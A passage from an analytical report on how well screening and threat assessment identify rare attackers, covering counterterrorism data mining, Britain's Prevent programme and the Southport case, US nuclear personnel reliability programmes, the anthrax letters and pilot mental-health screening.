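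The same technique works well against card fraud, where banks see many frauds and soon learn which of their guesses were right. Customers report payments they don't recognize, which reveals frauds the bank missed, and they call when the bank blocks a genuine payment. Most mistakes lead to nothing worse than a text message or an awkward moment at a till. When thieves change their methods, the bank has new examples within days. A counterterrorism agency, by contrast, has hardly any confirmed cases, may wait years to discover that it cleared the wrong person, and can do a lot of harm to someone it wrongly suspects.

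In *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), the National Research Council similarly concluded that identifying terrorists automatically by data mining was not feasible, and that pattern searches could at most help analysts decide where to look first. As GAO notes, the Council said that watching behaviour might be useful in counterterrorism, but found no scientific consensus that any such technique was ready. It wanted agencies to establish that a programme had a sound scientific basis before using it, and to let independent experts review the evidence.

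Experts can write a pattern without any past cases by working out what an attacker would have to do. Someone building a large bomb, for example, needs certain chemicals whatever their ideology. This favours narrow rules about necessary steps over broad profiles of people. An agency can run a new rule on ordinary records to see how many harmless people it flags, because nearly everyone in the records is harmless. But it can't measure how many attackers the rule would catch without past cases to test it on.

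### Links, deterrence and other crimes

Jonas and Harper supported data analysis that starts with a known suspect and follows links to other people. In August 2001 the FBI was looking for two men with ties to al-Qaeda, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, who had been living in the United States under their own names. Shared addresses, phone numbers and a frequent-flyer number connected them to several of the other hijackers. The right links are easy to pick out in hindsight, and investigators at the time would also have found flatmates and acquaintances who knew nothing about the plot. But they would have been checking dozens or hundreds of people instead of millions.

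Following links from known suspects has exposed unknown attackers. In 2009 the NSA was monitoring the email address of an al-Qaeda contact in Pakistan when a man in the United States wrote to ask for help with explosives. The FBI identified him as Najibullah Zazi and stopped his plan to bomb the New York subway. The Oversight Board described this case in a separate report in July 2014 on the surveillance of foreigners abroad, and counted about 30 cases in which that programme had first revealed an unknown terrorist or plot. The phone-records programme also followed links but achieved much less, partly because the FBI could get a suspect's call records with an ordinary legal order, so having everyone else's records in advance added little.

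Supporters also argue that screening deters people. A plotter who expects checks at the airport may give up, or may take longer and make more mistakes while trying to avoid the checks. A programme could deter people even if it never caught anyone, so the claim is hard to confirm or refute. Plotters would also have to know about the programme to be deterred by it, and Quiet Skies was secret for years. Some of those deterred would presumably choose a different target.

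The case for using passenger records in other police work is stronger. Germany made more than 1,500 arrests with them in 2025, and the European Commission describes how they led police to a man wanted for kidnapping and attempted murder, and then to his victim's body. A government could reasonably decide that such arrests justify the system. But the arrests are not evidence that the system can find an unknown mass killer, so the government should defend it as a way of catching fugitives and compare it with other ways of doing so.

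### Signs that a programme is failing

A missing confirmation rate is the easiest sign to spot. An agency that knows how many people it flagged should be able to say how many turned out to be what it was looking for. It may have good reason to keep its patterns secret, but publishing the confirmation rate would reveal little about them. Often the agency doesn't know the rate because nobody reports the outcomes to it, as happened to the TSA and some of the European units. Without those outcomes, it has no way to improve its patterns.

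Another sign is that the programme's successes began with something else, such as a tip from a relative or an informant. A 2014 study by the New America Foundation, a research organisation in Washington, examined the cases of 225 people linked to terrorism and found that bulk phone records had helped to start at most 1.8 per cent of the investigations. An auditor judging a claimed success should ask what the police already knew about the person before the computer flagged them.

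Agencies may also start to count catching other kinds of offenders as success. According to GAO, JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, criticised behaviour-detection programmes in 2008 for treating the capture of drug smugglers and people with outstanding warrants as proof that the programmes could catch terrorists. A smuggler may look nervous for reasons that do not apply to someone who expects to die for a cause.

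Growing backlogs are a sign that a screen flags more people than its staff can examine. In January 2006 the New York Times reported that FBI officials had complained that the NSA was sending them thousands of tips a month, and that nearly all led to dead ends or innocent Americans. Germany's unit has about 100 posts and reviewed 247,000 cases in 2025, or roughly ten per post each working day. It can manage this because its patterns flag only about one passenger in 38,000. If they flagged 1 per cent, the unit would have almost 1.8 million extra cases a year, and its staff would have to review each case much faster or leave most unread.

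## Assessing people who have been reported

When someone reports a colleague, a pupil or a son, the police have a reason to look at one particular person, which they rarely get from searching flight or phone records. Threat assessment starts from such a report. Assessors can speak to the person, the family and the school, so they usually have far more information than a computer has when it scores strangers. They still have to decide which reports to take seriously. Britain's Prevent programme, which tries to stop people becoming terrorists, makes that decision thousands of times a year, and in one notorious case it decided wrongly three times.

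### From a report to a decision

Schools, police forces and employers organise the work differently, but most teams follow the same steps. First someone triages the report, deciding quickly whether it needs an emergency response, a proper assessment or nothing. The police should come at once if a boy is said to have a gun in his bag, but a conversation may be enough if he drew one in an art lesson.

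If the report needs a proper assessment, the team gathers information from people who see different parts of the person's life. A teacher may have read the person's essays, a doctor may know about their delusions, and their parents may have found a knife under the bed. Each of them might not be very alarmed by the one thing they know.

The team then judges whether the person is moving towards violence. It looks for a grievance that the person thinks violence would settle, an interest in earlier attackers, attempts to get a weapon or visit a target, and signs that the person no longer cares what happens afterwards. It also looks for things that make violence less likely, such as a close friend or a willingness to accept help. Some teams use a checklist like the TRAP-18, though there is little good evidence that such checklists can pick out future attackers.

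Managing the case can mean counselling, psychiatric treatment, a warning to the likely target or, if the person has committed a crime, an arrest. The team reviews the case from time to time, because losing a job or getting divorced can make someone more dangerous, and closes it when the risk seems to have passed.

### Prevention still involves prediction

Deciding which reported people to manage involves prediction, even if nobody writes down a probability. People who do this work often say, as Reddy and colleagues do, that they prevent violence and do not need to predict it, but no team can manage everyone. If a team receives 100 reports and closes 80 of them, it does so because it thinks the people in the other 20 are more likely to do harm. If they are not, the team has done no better than choosing at random. Like any other test, this sorting produces false positives and false negatives.

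Threat assessment does reduce the harm of a false positive, which may mean no more than an hour with a counsellor. Some harm remains, though. Critics of Prevent say that a referral leaves a stigma. Anderson (2025), in *Lessons for Prevent*, an official review by a senior lawyer who was then the programme's interim commissioner, replies that taking part does not show up on employers' criminal record checks. But the police keep referral records for at least six years after closing a case, and the person on file is often a child. People can complain, and the Home Office promises in its *Letter from Home Secretary to Timothy Jacques* (2026) a decision by the end of 2026 on whether the commissioner's role in complaints needs legal powers.

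### What attackers gave away beforehand

Threat assessment depends on would-be attackers showing some sign of what they intend, and many do. *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (2018), by Silver, Simons and Craun of the FBI, examined 63 people who carried out shootings in the United States between 2000 and 2013. Thirty-five, or 56 per cent, had leaked their intent to a third party. Leakage was more common among the young. Seven of the eight shooters under 18 had done so, compared with 28 of the 55 adults. On average, people around each shooter had noticed four or five kinds of worrying behaviour. In 41 per cent of cases someone reported the behaviour to the police, but in more than half of cases at least one person who noticed something did nothing.

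The US Secret Service found a similar pattern in schools. Its study with the Department of Education, the *Safe School Initiative* (2002), covered 37 attacks by 41 current or former pupils between 1974 and 2000. In 81 per cent of the attacks, at least one other person knew that the attacker was thinking about or planning the attack. Only 17 per cent of the attackers had threatened their target directly, so a school that acted only on direct threats would have missed most of these attackers. A later Secret Service study, *Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (2023), looked at 173 attacks between 2016 and 2020 and found that about three-quarters of the attackers had worried people who knew them.

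These percentages are estimates of sensitivity, the share of attackers who leak. A head teacher with a worrying report needs to know how many people who say such things go on to attack, which can't be worked out from a study of attackers alone. For a rough comparison, 12.8 per cent of ordinary people in the survey by Clemmow and colleagues said they had expressed a desire to hurt others. If that were equivalent to leakage, the likelihood ratio would be only a little over 4, about the same as for the imaginary polygraph with its suspicious threshold.

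Specific leakage is probably much stronger evidence than this ratio suggests, because telling a friend which classmates one will shoot on Friday must be much rarer than saying in a temper that one would like to hit somebody. How much stronger is unknown. To find out, researchers would have to identify many people who made equally specific remarks and see what became of them, including those who never came near an attack.

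Two other features of these studies make leakage look more useful than it may be. Investigators question friends and relatives after the killing, when a remark that nobody thought about at the time has taken on a new meaning. The FBI also left out many shootings because the police files had too little detail, and the files may be most detailed where the attacker had talked most. Studies of foiled plots also overrepresent leakage, because a plot that nobody hears about is unlikely to be stopped. *Averting Targeted School Violence* (2021), a Secret Service study of 67 school plots that the authorities had stopped, found that nearly all the plotters had told someone, but this mostly shows how plots get stopped.

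Still, the studies are a good reason to give bystanders an easy way to report what they hear. They also suggest that those bystanders will be friends, classmates and relatives.

### Do the teams reduce violence?

Most of the outcome research comes from schools. Dewey Cornell, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, developed a method in which a school team first decides whether a threat is "transient", such as an angry remark that the pupil takes back, or "substantive", meaning that the pupil may intend to carry it out. In an early trial in 35 Virginia schools, teams dealt with 188 threats and resolved about 70 per cent as transient. None of the 188 threats is known to have been carried out.

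Virginia then required every public school to have a threat assessment team. *Student Threat Assessment as a Standard School Safety Practice* (Cornell, Maeng and colleagues, 2018) analysed 1,865 cases from 785 schools. The odds that a pupil would try to carry out a threat were about 12 times as high if the team had classified it as serious, though the true odds ratio could plausibly be as low as 5 or as high as 30. This is better evidence than most checklists for extremism can offer, because it includes many people who made threats and did nothing. But the schools reported both the classification and the outcome, and a team that already knew about an attempt may have remembered the threat as serious. Staff also watch pupils more closely once they are worried about them, which makes them more likely to notice an attempt.

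Across Cornell's research, pupils carried out only about 1 per cent of the threats that teams assessed, and what they did was generally far less serious than murder. Pupils hardly ever carry out their threats anyway, so the teams should not be credited with preventing the other 99 per cent.

The strongest comparison comes from a randomised trial. *A Randomized Controlled Study of the Virginia Student Threat Assessment Guidelines* (Cornell, Allen and Fan, 2012) randomly assigned 40 schools either to adopt the guidelines or to wait, and followed 201 pupils who made threats. Pupils in the schools that adopted the guidelines had about four times the odds of getting counselling and about a third of the odds of a long suspension, compared with pupils in the schools that waited. These benefits are worth having in themselves, but the trial was far too small to show whether the guidelines prevent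 killings.

London's Fixated Threat Assessment Centre, which the police and the National Health Service set up in 2006, handles people fixated on politicians and the royal family who bombard them with letters or turn up at their homes. *The Fixated Threat Assessment Centre* (James, Kerrigan and colleagues, 2010) describes the unit's first 100 cases. Of these people, 86 had a psychotic illness. After the unit intervened, local services admitted 57 to hospital and community psychiatric teams took on another 26. The unit's level of concern fell to low in about 80 per cent of cases.

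A later study by James and Farnham (2016), *Outcome and Efficacy of Interventions by a Public Figure Threat Assessment and Management Unit*, compared the same people before and after the unit intervened, and found less worrying behaviour and fewer dealings with the police afterwards. But people come to the unit's attention when they are at their worst, so many would have calmed down without it, and the study had no untreated group to show how many. Still, most of these people were seriously ill and not getting care, so finding them a psychiatrist was probably right even if none of them would ever have hurt a politician. That reason doesn't apply to a healthy person who wants to commit mass murder.

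### How Prevent sorts its referrals

Anyone in England, Scotland or Wales can refer a person to Prevent, and teachers, doctors and council staff have a legal duty to watch for people at risk of being drawn into terrorism. The Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026) describes a referral as a safeguarding measure that does not lead to a criminal record.

As Anderson explains, a police intelligence unit first checks the name against its records, partly to make sure nobody is already investigating the person. A specialist officer then makes an initial assessment. Under current guidance, the officer should gather more information if there is a reasonable suspicion of a relevant concern, "however minor". The next test is stricter, and the police may send the case on only if they have reasonable grounds to believe the person is vulnerable to being drawn into terrorism.

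Cases that pass go to a Channel panel, a monthly meeting where the local council, police, schools, health services and others decide whether to adopt the case. If they do, they can offer help with education or housing, or a mentor to talk through the person's beliefs with them, usually for at least four to six sessions. The panel reviews progress six and twelve months after the person leaves Channel. Channel is voluntary. If someone refuses, the police can manage the risk with other agencies but cannot force the person to see a mentor.

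The newest figures cover the year to September 2025. The number of referrals in England and Wales comes from *Extreme right-wing ideology drives surge in referrals to UK anti-terror scheme* (Rennolds, 2026), and the figures for later stages come from ASIS International's *UK Extremism Intervention Program Saw Record Referrals in 2025*. The figures for 2023–24 come from Anderson.

| Stage | Year to March 2024 | Year to September 2025 |
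|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 6,922 | 10,293 |
| Sent to a Channel panel | about 900 | 2,159 |
| Adopted by the panel | 512 | 1,810 |
| Agreed to accept support | not given | about 1,010 |
| Adopted, as a share of referrals | 7% | 18% |

According to STV News' *Nearly 10,000 people referred to UK anti-terror programme in decade high*, the 10,293 referrals concerned 9,957 people, because some were referred more than once. Only about one referral in ten led to a person accepting support, though a few more people may have agreed later.

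Referrals rose by about half between the two periods, while adoptions rose three and a half times. Either the reports had become more serious or officials had become less willing to turn people away. The second explanation seems at least partly right, since Southport had made everyone more cautious. The National Audit Office's *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026) found that panels were discussing more borderline cases and that the 159 panels in England and Wales risked deciding similar cases differently. It recommends that the Home Office settle on a single view of where the threshold lies. If two panels would decide the same teenager's case differently, at least one is making an error that does not show up in the national totals.

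In the latest year, 56 per cent of referrals concerned people with no identified ideology, and panels adopted only 7 per cent of these. Another 818 referrals were about a fascination with extreme violence or mass-casualty attacks, nearly as many as the 860 about Islamist extremism. Schools and colleges make the most referrals, and the largest age group is 11 to 15. In 2023–24 only 2 per cent of referrals came from friends and family, who are often the ones to hear an attacker's plans.

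None of these numbers measures how often Prevent is right. A person who leaves Channel and never commits an attack may have been harmless all along, so Anderson calls the programme's successes "unknowable". Measuring its effect would require a comparison group of similar people who got no help, which is ethically awkward. It would also require a long wait, since both of the killers he reviewed struck at least three years after Prevent had closed their cases. He is still sure that Channel has turned some people away from terrorism, and his team checked four such cases against official files or with the mentors. The National Audit Office also found evidence that support benefits people, but it could not show that this reduces terrorism, so it did not give its usual verdict on value for money.

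### The Southport case

On 29 July 2024 Axel Rudakubana, then 17, attacked a children's dance workshop in Southport, England, with a kitchen knife. He killed three girls aged six, seven and nine, and seriously injured eight other children and two adults. At his home the police found an al-Qaeda training manual and a crude preparation of ricin. The ricin could have supplied hundreds of fatal doses if he had purified it. The judge concluded that he had long been preparing for a mass killing and would probably have used the ricin eventually. The court did not sentence him as a terrorist because there was no evidence that he acted for a political or religious cause.

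His school had referred him to Prevent three times. The first referral, on 5 December 2019, came from a teacher at the unit he attended after another school expelled him. He was 13. The teacher reported that he had admitted taking a knife to his old school ten times to "stab someone", had searched for American school shootings during a lesson, and had made graphic remarks about violence. The form listed his ideology as "School Massacre Ideology". Six days later he went back to his old school with a hockey stick, hit a pupil with it, and was arrested with a knife in his rucksack.

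The officials who looked at the case disagreed. Anderson found that a joint assessment team, which knew about the arrest, preferred to continue with the case and recommended telling the Channel panel, but the local intelligence unit recorded no counter-terrorism concern. According to the UK government's first review of the referrals, Prevent officers spoke to the boy, who explained his searches, and the police closed the case on 31 January 2020. In 2021 the school referred him twice more, over posts about the Libyan dictator Muammar Gaddafi and reading about a terrorist attack at London Bridge. The police closed both cases at the first stage, the second in May 2021, and no Channel panel ever discussed him.

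The main reason was that he did not seem to have a terrorist ideology. The first review concluded that the police had given this too much weight and closed the case too early. In June 2019, six months before the first referral, the heads of Prevent at the Home Office and in the police had already asked panels to treat an "obsessive interest in public massacres of any kind" as a possible sign of vulnerability. Anderson thought the police should at least have gathered more information, but left questions of individual blame to the public inquiry.

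That inquiry, led by the retired judge Sir Adrian Fulford, published its first report in April 2026. The report (Southport Inquiry, 2026) found that all three referrals should have gone to Channel, given what the police ought to have known. It put more emphasis on the finding that no organisation had taken charge of the danger he posed to other people. The local police thought that Prevent was in charge once someone had been referred. A forensic mental health service closed his case in March 2020 without a structured assessment of the risk to others. Council social workers repeatedly passed his case down to a voluntary family support service, which repeatedly closed it although its help had made little or no difference. Fulford calls this a "merry-go-round" and says that ending it is the report's most important conclusion.

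The agencies also lost information over time, and by late 2021, when the risk was growing, they no longer properly understood what had happened in 2019. Some staff excused his behaviour because of his autism, nobody properly monitored what he did online, and many worried more about harm to him than about harm he might do.

The clearest missed chance came outside Prevent, on 17 March 2022, when police dealt with Rudakubana after he had carried a knife on a bus but did not arrest him. Police Professional's *‘Fundamental failure’ by police and agencies to assess risk* reports that the force has since accepted that it could have arrested him. According to V2 Radio's *Axel Rudakubana's parents could have prevented Southport attack, inquiry finds*, Fulford thinks that officers who judged the incident in the light of his history would have arrested him and then learned about the manual and the ricin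 seeds.

This "what if" is more convincing than the one about Channel. A mentor might have helped, but the boy or his parents could have refused one, and they might well have, since he was withdrawing from every other service. An arrest would have produced physical evidence of what he was doing instead of an argument about what was in his mind, and ricin seeds would have been hard to explain away.

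In written submissions to the Southport Inquiry in December 2025, the regional counter-terrorism force disputed some of the criticism of the police, arguing that witnesses had relied selectively on the earlier reviews. The UK government told Parliament that it has introduced a new assessment framework and compulsory training for case officers, and that a senior officer must now approve the closure of a repeat referral. Local Government Lawyer's *Southport inquiry finds fundamental failure* says the inquiry will consider which single body should co-ordinate such cases in its second report, due in spring 2027.

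### Other attackers whom the authorities knew

Southport is one of several attacks by people who had already come to the authorities' attention, but the failures differed. In Ali Harbi Ali's case, the failure was in management, after triage had worked. His school in south London referred him to Prevent in 2014, and a Channel panel adopted his case. The police commissioned seven mentoring sessions, but only one meeting took place, at which he hid his real beliefs, and nobody carried out the review due six months later. He murdered the Member of Parliament Sir David Amess in 2021.

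Even so, better management might not have saved Amess. Ali bought the knife in 2016, five years before the killing. Counter-terrorism officers told the coroner that Ali had deliberately "gone dark", and the coroner saw nothing to suggest that longer supervision would have uncovered the plan. Anderson agreed that no one could be sure of a different outcome.

In Plymouth in 2021, a man killed five people after someone had proposed referring him to Prevent. *The Prevent Counter-Terrorism Strategy After Southport* notes that officials had decided he was not a terrorism risk because he had no clear ideology, the same reasoning as at Southport. Salman Abedi, who killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena in 2017, was never referred, though the public inquiry found that he should have been, as Middle East Eye reports. Shawcross's *Independent Review of Prevent* (2023) examines the case of Ahmed Hassan,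 who set off a bomb on a London train in 2017 while he was receiving support through Channel. A better test at triage might have helped in Plymouth and Southport, but it could not have helped with Abedi, who was never referred, or Hassan, who was already in Channel.

### Why a missed case looks obvious afterwards

After an attack, investigators read everything written about one person, but the officer who closed that person's file was handling many cases with only a few pages on each. One officer involved in the Southport referrals told the Southport Inquiry in 2025 that he had dealt with so many cases that he had no direct memory of those referrals until the inquiry contacted him. The officer in Ali's case could not remember him even after reading the review.

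An invented example shows how a good triage system can still produce such cases. Suppose that 10 of the latest year's 10,293 referrals concerned people who would go on to attack someone, each referred once, and that the police sent 8 of these cases to a Channel panel. That would be a sensitivity of 80 per cent, higher than that of most of the violence instruments. The panels would see 2,159 cases, of which about 1 in 270 would involve a future attacker. The 8,134 cases that went no further would include the other two, or about 1 in 4,000. An officer who closed any one of those cases would almost certainly have been right. Yet each of the two attacks would become a national scandal, with records showing that a school had given a warning and an officer had closed the case.

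The other 8,132 would get no attention, and some of their files would be just as alarming. The Children's Commissioner for England counted 4,715 referrals of children in the year to March 2025, of which about 3,700 (79 per cent) were closed without going any further in the programme. Some of those children had presumably carried a knife or read about massacres. Nobody can say how unusual Rudakubana looked in 2019 without knowing how many had done so and what they did next.

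Researchers could find out by taking every closed file from a given year, removing anything learned later, and picking out those that resemble the Southport referral. They could then check those people's police records five or ten years on. If 1 in 20 had gone on to serious violence, closing such cases would be reckless. If it were 1 in 5,000, the police could still decide to offer them all help, but would have little reason to treat them as likely killers. The government has reviewed old cases since Southport to see whether officers handled them correctly and whether the risk has changed, so much of the material must already be in one place.

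Some of the mistakes were failures even by the standards of the day. The joint assessment team wanted the Southport case to continue, and carrying out Ali's six-month review required no foresight. It is harder to judge the threshold itself fairly, because the public sees only one kind of error at a time. In 2023 Shawcross complained that Prevent was taking in too many people who had no clear ideology and were of doubtful relevance to counter-terrorism, and said he knew of no terrorist attack in Britain by anyone of that type. Eighteen months later, after the Southport attack, critics complained that Prevent had turned such a person away.

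## Certifying people for posts where one person could cause a disaster

Threat assessment starts only after someone has caused concern. An employer filling a dangerous post can screen people before that, because it chooses who gets the job and can make medical checks and drug tests a condition of keeping it. The United States has two large programmes that screen people for nuclear work. The Defense Department's Personnel Reliability Program, which dates from the early 1960s, covers people who operate, maintain or guard nuclear weapons. The Energy Department, whose contractors build the weapons, runs the Human Reliability Program.

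### How the Defense Department certifies people

The Department of Defense sets the rules in its manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, last amended in 2022). Commanders first decide which posts need certification, and must keep the number as low as the mission allows. Pilots and missile crews, who could help launch a weapon, hold "critical" posts. Crane operators and armed guards, who can get close to a weapon but lack the technical knowledge to tamper with it unnoticed, hold "controlled" posts. Some posts at the same base, such as a cook's, need no certification.

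Candidates need a Top Secret clearance for a critical post and a Secret clearance for a controlled one. A certifying official reads each candidate's personnel file and interviews them in person. Medical staff review the candidate's health records and order a mental health consultation only if they see a reason for one. The candidate also takes a drug test. The official then makes an "overall common sense judgment" rather than calculating a score.

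Certified people remain under observation. The certifying official must see them often enough to notice changes, and the certified people must report their own problems and each other's. Investigators repeat the background check every five years. People in some command-and-control posts also face random polygraph tests, despite the weaknesses described earlier.

If a problem comes up, the official can suspend someone from nuclear duties for three months at a time, up to a year. Anyone who seems suicidal comes off duty until they have a mental health assessment. Permanent removal, or decertification, requires written reasons within 15 working days and the agreement of a more senior official. The Army and Navy then accept a written rebuttal, and the Navy also allows an appeal against the senior official's decision, according to ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with security clearances.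 In the Air Force, people can only ask a higher authority to reconsider.

Some grounds lead to automatic removal, such as ever having used a drug that can cause flashbacks. Another is the certifying official's "loss of confidence" in someone's reliability, so an official can remove a person without proving any particular fault.

### How the Energy Department's programme differs

The Energy Department's *Human Reliability Program* rules (Code of Federal Regulations, 2004) cover people who work with nuclear explosives, have access to large quantities of weapons-grade material, or know the weak points in the protection of nuclear shipments. Certification lasts one year, and any doubt counts against the candidate. To renew it, each person needs a supervisor's review, a medical assessment, a manager's evaluation and a security specialist's check.

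According to a Department of Energy guide, candidates must take a written psychological test and have an interview with a psychologist. They repeat the interview every year and the test every three years. They also take random drug and alcohol tests at least once every 12 months. A person with a breath alcohol reading of 0.02, a quarter of the usual American limit for driving, must go home and stay off these duties for 24 hours. Anyone off sick for five days or more must see the site's medical staff before returning.

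A supervisor who has good reason to believe someone is unreliable must remove that person from their duties at once and give written reasons within 24 hours. The removal alone does not affect pay. A certifying official then reinstates the person, extends the removal while the person gets treatment, or revokes the certification. Someone who loses certification has 20 working days to ask for reconsideration or a hearing, with witnesses and a lawyer at their own expense. After a hearing, an Under Secretary makes the final decision.

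The number of people the programme covers is unclear. A Federal Register notice (2019) estimates that 43,960 people a year fill in its forms, and another puts the figure at 41,321. These estimates may count some people more than once.

### What removal rates measure

The Defense Department's programme has better figures, though they are old. *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) collects the department's annual returns. In 1975 the programme covered 119,625 people and removed 5,128 of them, or 4.3 per cent. In 1990 it covered 66,510 and removed 1,900, or 2.9 per cent. Over the whole period it removed 66,133 people.

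| Reason for removal, 1975–1990 | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 19,863 | 30.0% |
| Mental, physical or character traits | 13,413 | 20.3% |
| Court martial, serious conviction or contempt for authority | 10,660 | 16.1% |
| Poor attitude or motivation | 10,132 | 15.3% |
| Alcohol abuse | 6,919 | 10.5% |
| Negligence | 5,146 | 7.8% |

Hostile intent is not on the list, nor is it one of the nine categories on the department's current reporting form, which include debt, sexual harassment and physical illness. These totals could include would-be saboteurs, perhaps counted under criminal convictions, but it is impossible to tell from the figures how many there were.

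The removal rate mostly depends on things other than malicious intent. It fell from nearly 5 per cent in the early 1980s to about 3 per cent by 1990. Abrams thinks the main reason was that the armed forces had begun drug testing and a "zero tolerance" policy in 1981, so the fall is evidence about drug use rather than sabotage. Chirayath's *Analysis of Human Reliability Program Data* (2024) found that workers at American nuclear power plants fail drug and alcohol tests about as often as people in transport jobs.

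The 1990 figure is the number of people the programme caught and removed over a year, so it does not support Abrams's conclusion that at least 1,900 unstable people were serving in the nuclear forces at any one time. The number of unstable people serving on a given day would depend on how long the programme took to catch each one and how many it never caught.

No certified person is publicly known to have tried to set off a nuclear weapon, but this is also weak evidence that the screening works. Adding up Abrams's yearly totals gives about 1.65 million person-years of service. At Sageman's rate of 3 new terrorists per 100 million people a year, a random group of that size would produce about 0.05 terrorists. So there would probably have been no known attempts even without screening, unless attackers had made a special effort to get these jobs.

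### What auditors found

GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992) reviewed four nuclear sites and found that officials had certified people with drink-driving convictions or past drug use without recording why they thought this acceptable. Some sites had no formal training for the staff who ran the programme day to day. A senior Pentagon official told GAO that reports from colleagues rarely alerted supervisors to a problem.

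According to Abrams, in the year from January 1989 a certified guard at the Bangor submarine base in Washington state shot himself on duty, and three other certified men connected with the base killed seven people between them. One of the three, Shyam Drizpaul, a technician on a missile submarine, shot two shipmates and a pawnshop clerk before killing himself. His shipmates had known that he drank heavily, carried an unauthorised handgun and said he would have no problem killing anyone. The guard who shot himself on duty had talked about suicide and reincarnation, but his comrades did not report it because he was always "joking around".

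None of these men tried to misuse a nuclear weapon, and Abrams chose the base because of these events, so the cases are not evidence of how often certified people turn violent. They do show that the official responsible for certification may learn of such behaviour only after others have. By the time of the audit, the Pentagon was drafting a rule that would require certified people to report it.

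Later audits of the Energy Department found administrative failures. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, two employees of a guard contractor kept working for up to six days after an official had decided to remove them, because the removal letter was slow to reach the office that restricts access. Nobody there kept a complete list of removals, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Allegations of Mismanagement of the Human Reliability Program* (2017). The department has a separate Insider Threat Program, which should combine what different offices know about its employees and contractors. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2023) found that the program still lacked seven required measures eight years after its launch, partly because two offices shared responsibility for it.

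These audits checked whether staff followed the rules. They did not test whether people who pass certification are less likely to commit sabotage than people who fail.

### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and at least 17 others fell ill. The FBI spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, a former Army researcher who had nothing to do with the attacks, and the government later agreed to pay him $5.8 million. Investigators then turned to Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court tested the evidence against him.

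The FBI's case was circumstantial. Genetic markers linked the spores in the letters to a flask in Ivins's charge, and he had spent unusually long hours alone in his laboratory at night shortly before the mailings. But other people had access to material from the flask, and searches of his home and cars found no spores from the attack. Some colleagues doubted that he could have dried the spores unnoticed. In 2011 a National Research Council committee concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from. GAO later criticised how the FBI had validated its genetic tests. No one has established a motive, though Schouten (2019), in *NC3 Insider Threats*, suggests several, including a wish to restore his standing at work and a financial interest in a vaccine patent.

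Ivins's mental illness is much less in doubt. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts, including Schouten, studied his sealed medical records after his death. He had long been obsessed with a student sorority and had broken into its houses. In 2000 he told a counsellor about a plan to poison a young woman he knew. The panel concluded that his history should have disqualified him from secret work, and that the Army could have discovered that history if anyone had followed up on what was in his records. The panel's members knew when they read the records that the FBI considered him a murderer, which may have made the warning signs look clearer than they were.

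A thorough check of medical records could have kept an unstable man away from anthrax, which may well have been justified even if he was innocent. But it could have prevented the attack only if the FBI was right that he carried it out.

### Clearing people to work with dangerous pathogens

After the attacks, Congress required everyone with access to the most dangerous pathogens and toxins to pass an FBI check. The FBI checks each applicant against its databases and refuses certain people, including those with serious convictions, unlawful drug users, fugitives, people a court has committed to a mental institution and people with links to terrorism. By 2009 it had checked more than 30,000 people and refused roughly 200, or less than 1 per cent.

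Ivins passed this check and kept his access for several more years. He had no criminal conviction, and no court had committed him to a hospital, so a search of official records could not have revealed what his therapists knew.

His death led to proposals for screening closer to that of the nuclear programmes, including psychological tests. Two advisory bodies reviewed the idea in 2009 and were sceptical. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, in *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents*, advised against a national reliability programme because the evidence that such programmes stop malicious insiders was too limited to justify the burden on laboratories. It also feared that intrusive checks would drive scientists out of the field. A National Research Council committee, in *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins*,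 found no screening tool that could reliably identify a future attacker. Both bodies preferred to encourage laboratory staff to look out for each other and raise concerns.

Since 2013, the US government has required laboratories that hold the most dangerous biological agents, including anthrax, to assess each person's suitability before granting access and to keep monitoring it afterwards. The FBI now repeats its own check on each person every three years instead of every five.

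### Andreas Lubitz and the screening of pilots

Airline pilots are also in a position to kill many people, and they need a medical certificate to fly. On 24 March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, a 27-year-old co-pilot with the German airline Germanwings, waited until the captain had left the cockpit and then locked the door. He set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet, and the captain could not break in. About ten minutes later the aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

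France's air accident investigators, the BEA, reconstructed Lubitz's medical history. He had interrupted his training in 2008 because of severe depression. The German authorities gave him a new certificate in 2009, with a note that it would become invalid if the depression returned. Aviation doctors who knew about his past illness examined him every year, the last time in July 2014, and found him fit.

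His symptoms returned that December. He saw several private doctors, one of whom recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks before the crash. Doctors also signed him off sick, including for the day of the crash, but he did not tell the airline. None of the doctors alerted the aviation authorities. German doctors can face prosecution for breaking confidentiality, and although the law allows exceptions in an emergency, the BEA found it unclear when these applied.

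Lubitz's responsibility, unlike Ivins's, is not seriously in doubt. A doctor had recognised that Lubitz was gravely ill, but the information never reached anyone who could stop him flying.

Almost no suicidal pilots would kill their passengers, so the risk of a deliberate crash does not by itself justify grounding every depressed pilot. *Airplane Pilot Mental Health and Suicidal Thoughts* (Wu et al., 2016) reports an anonymous survey of airline pilots. Of the 1,848 who answered the questions on depression, 12.6 per cent met the threshold for it and 4.1 per cent had had suicidal thoughts in the previous two weeks. At that rate, a workforce of 100,000 would include 4,100 pilots with recent suicidal thoughts, yet pilots have deliberately crashed only a handful of airliners worldwide over several decades. A suicidal pilot still needs help and probably should not be flying.

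In 2015 an expert committee advised the US aviation regulator against adding routine psychological tests, because there was no convincing evidence that they would improve safety. European airlines, by contrast, must now assess pilots psychologically before employing them and give all pilots access to a confidential support programme.

### Why people conceal illness and colleagues stay silent

Lubitz had good reason to think honesty would end his career, and many other pilots share that fear. Hoffman and colleagues (2022), in *Healthcare Avoidance in Aircraft Pilots Due to Concern for Aeromedical Certificate Loss*, surveyed 3,765 American pilots. Fifty-six per cent said they had avoided seeking medical care because they worried about losing their certificate, and 27 per cent said they had withheld or misrepresented information on a health questionnaire.

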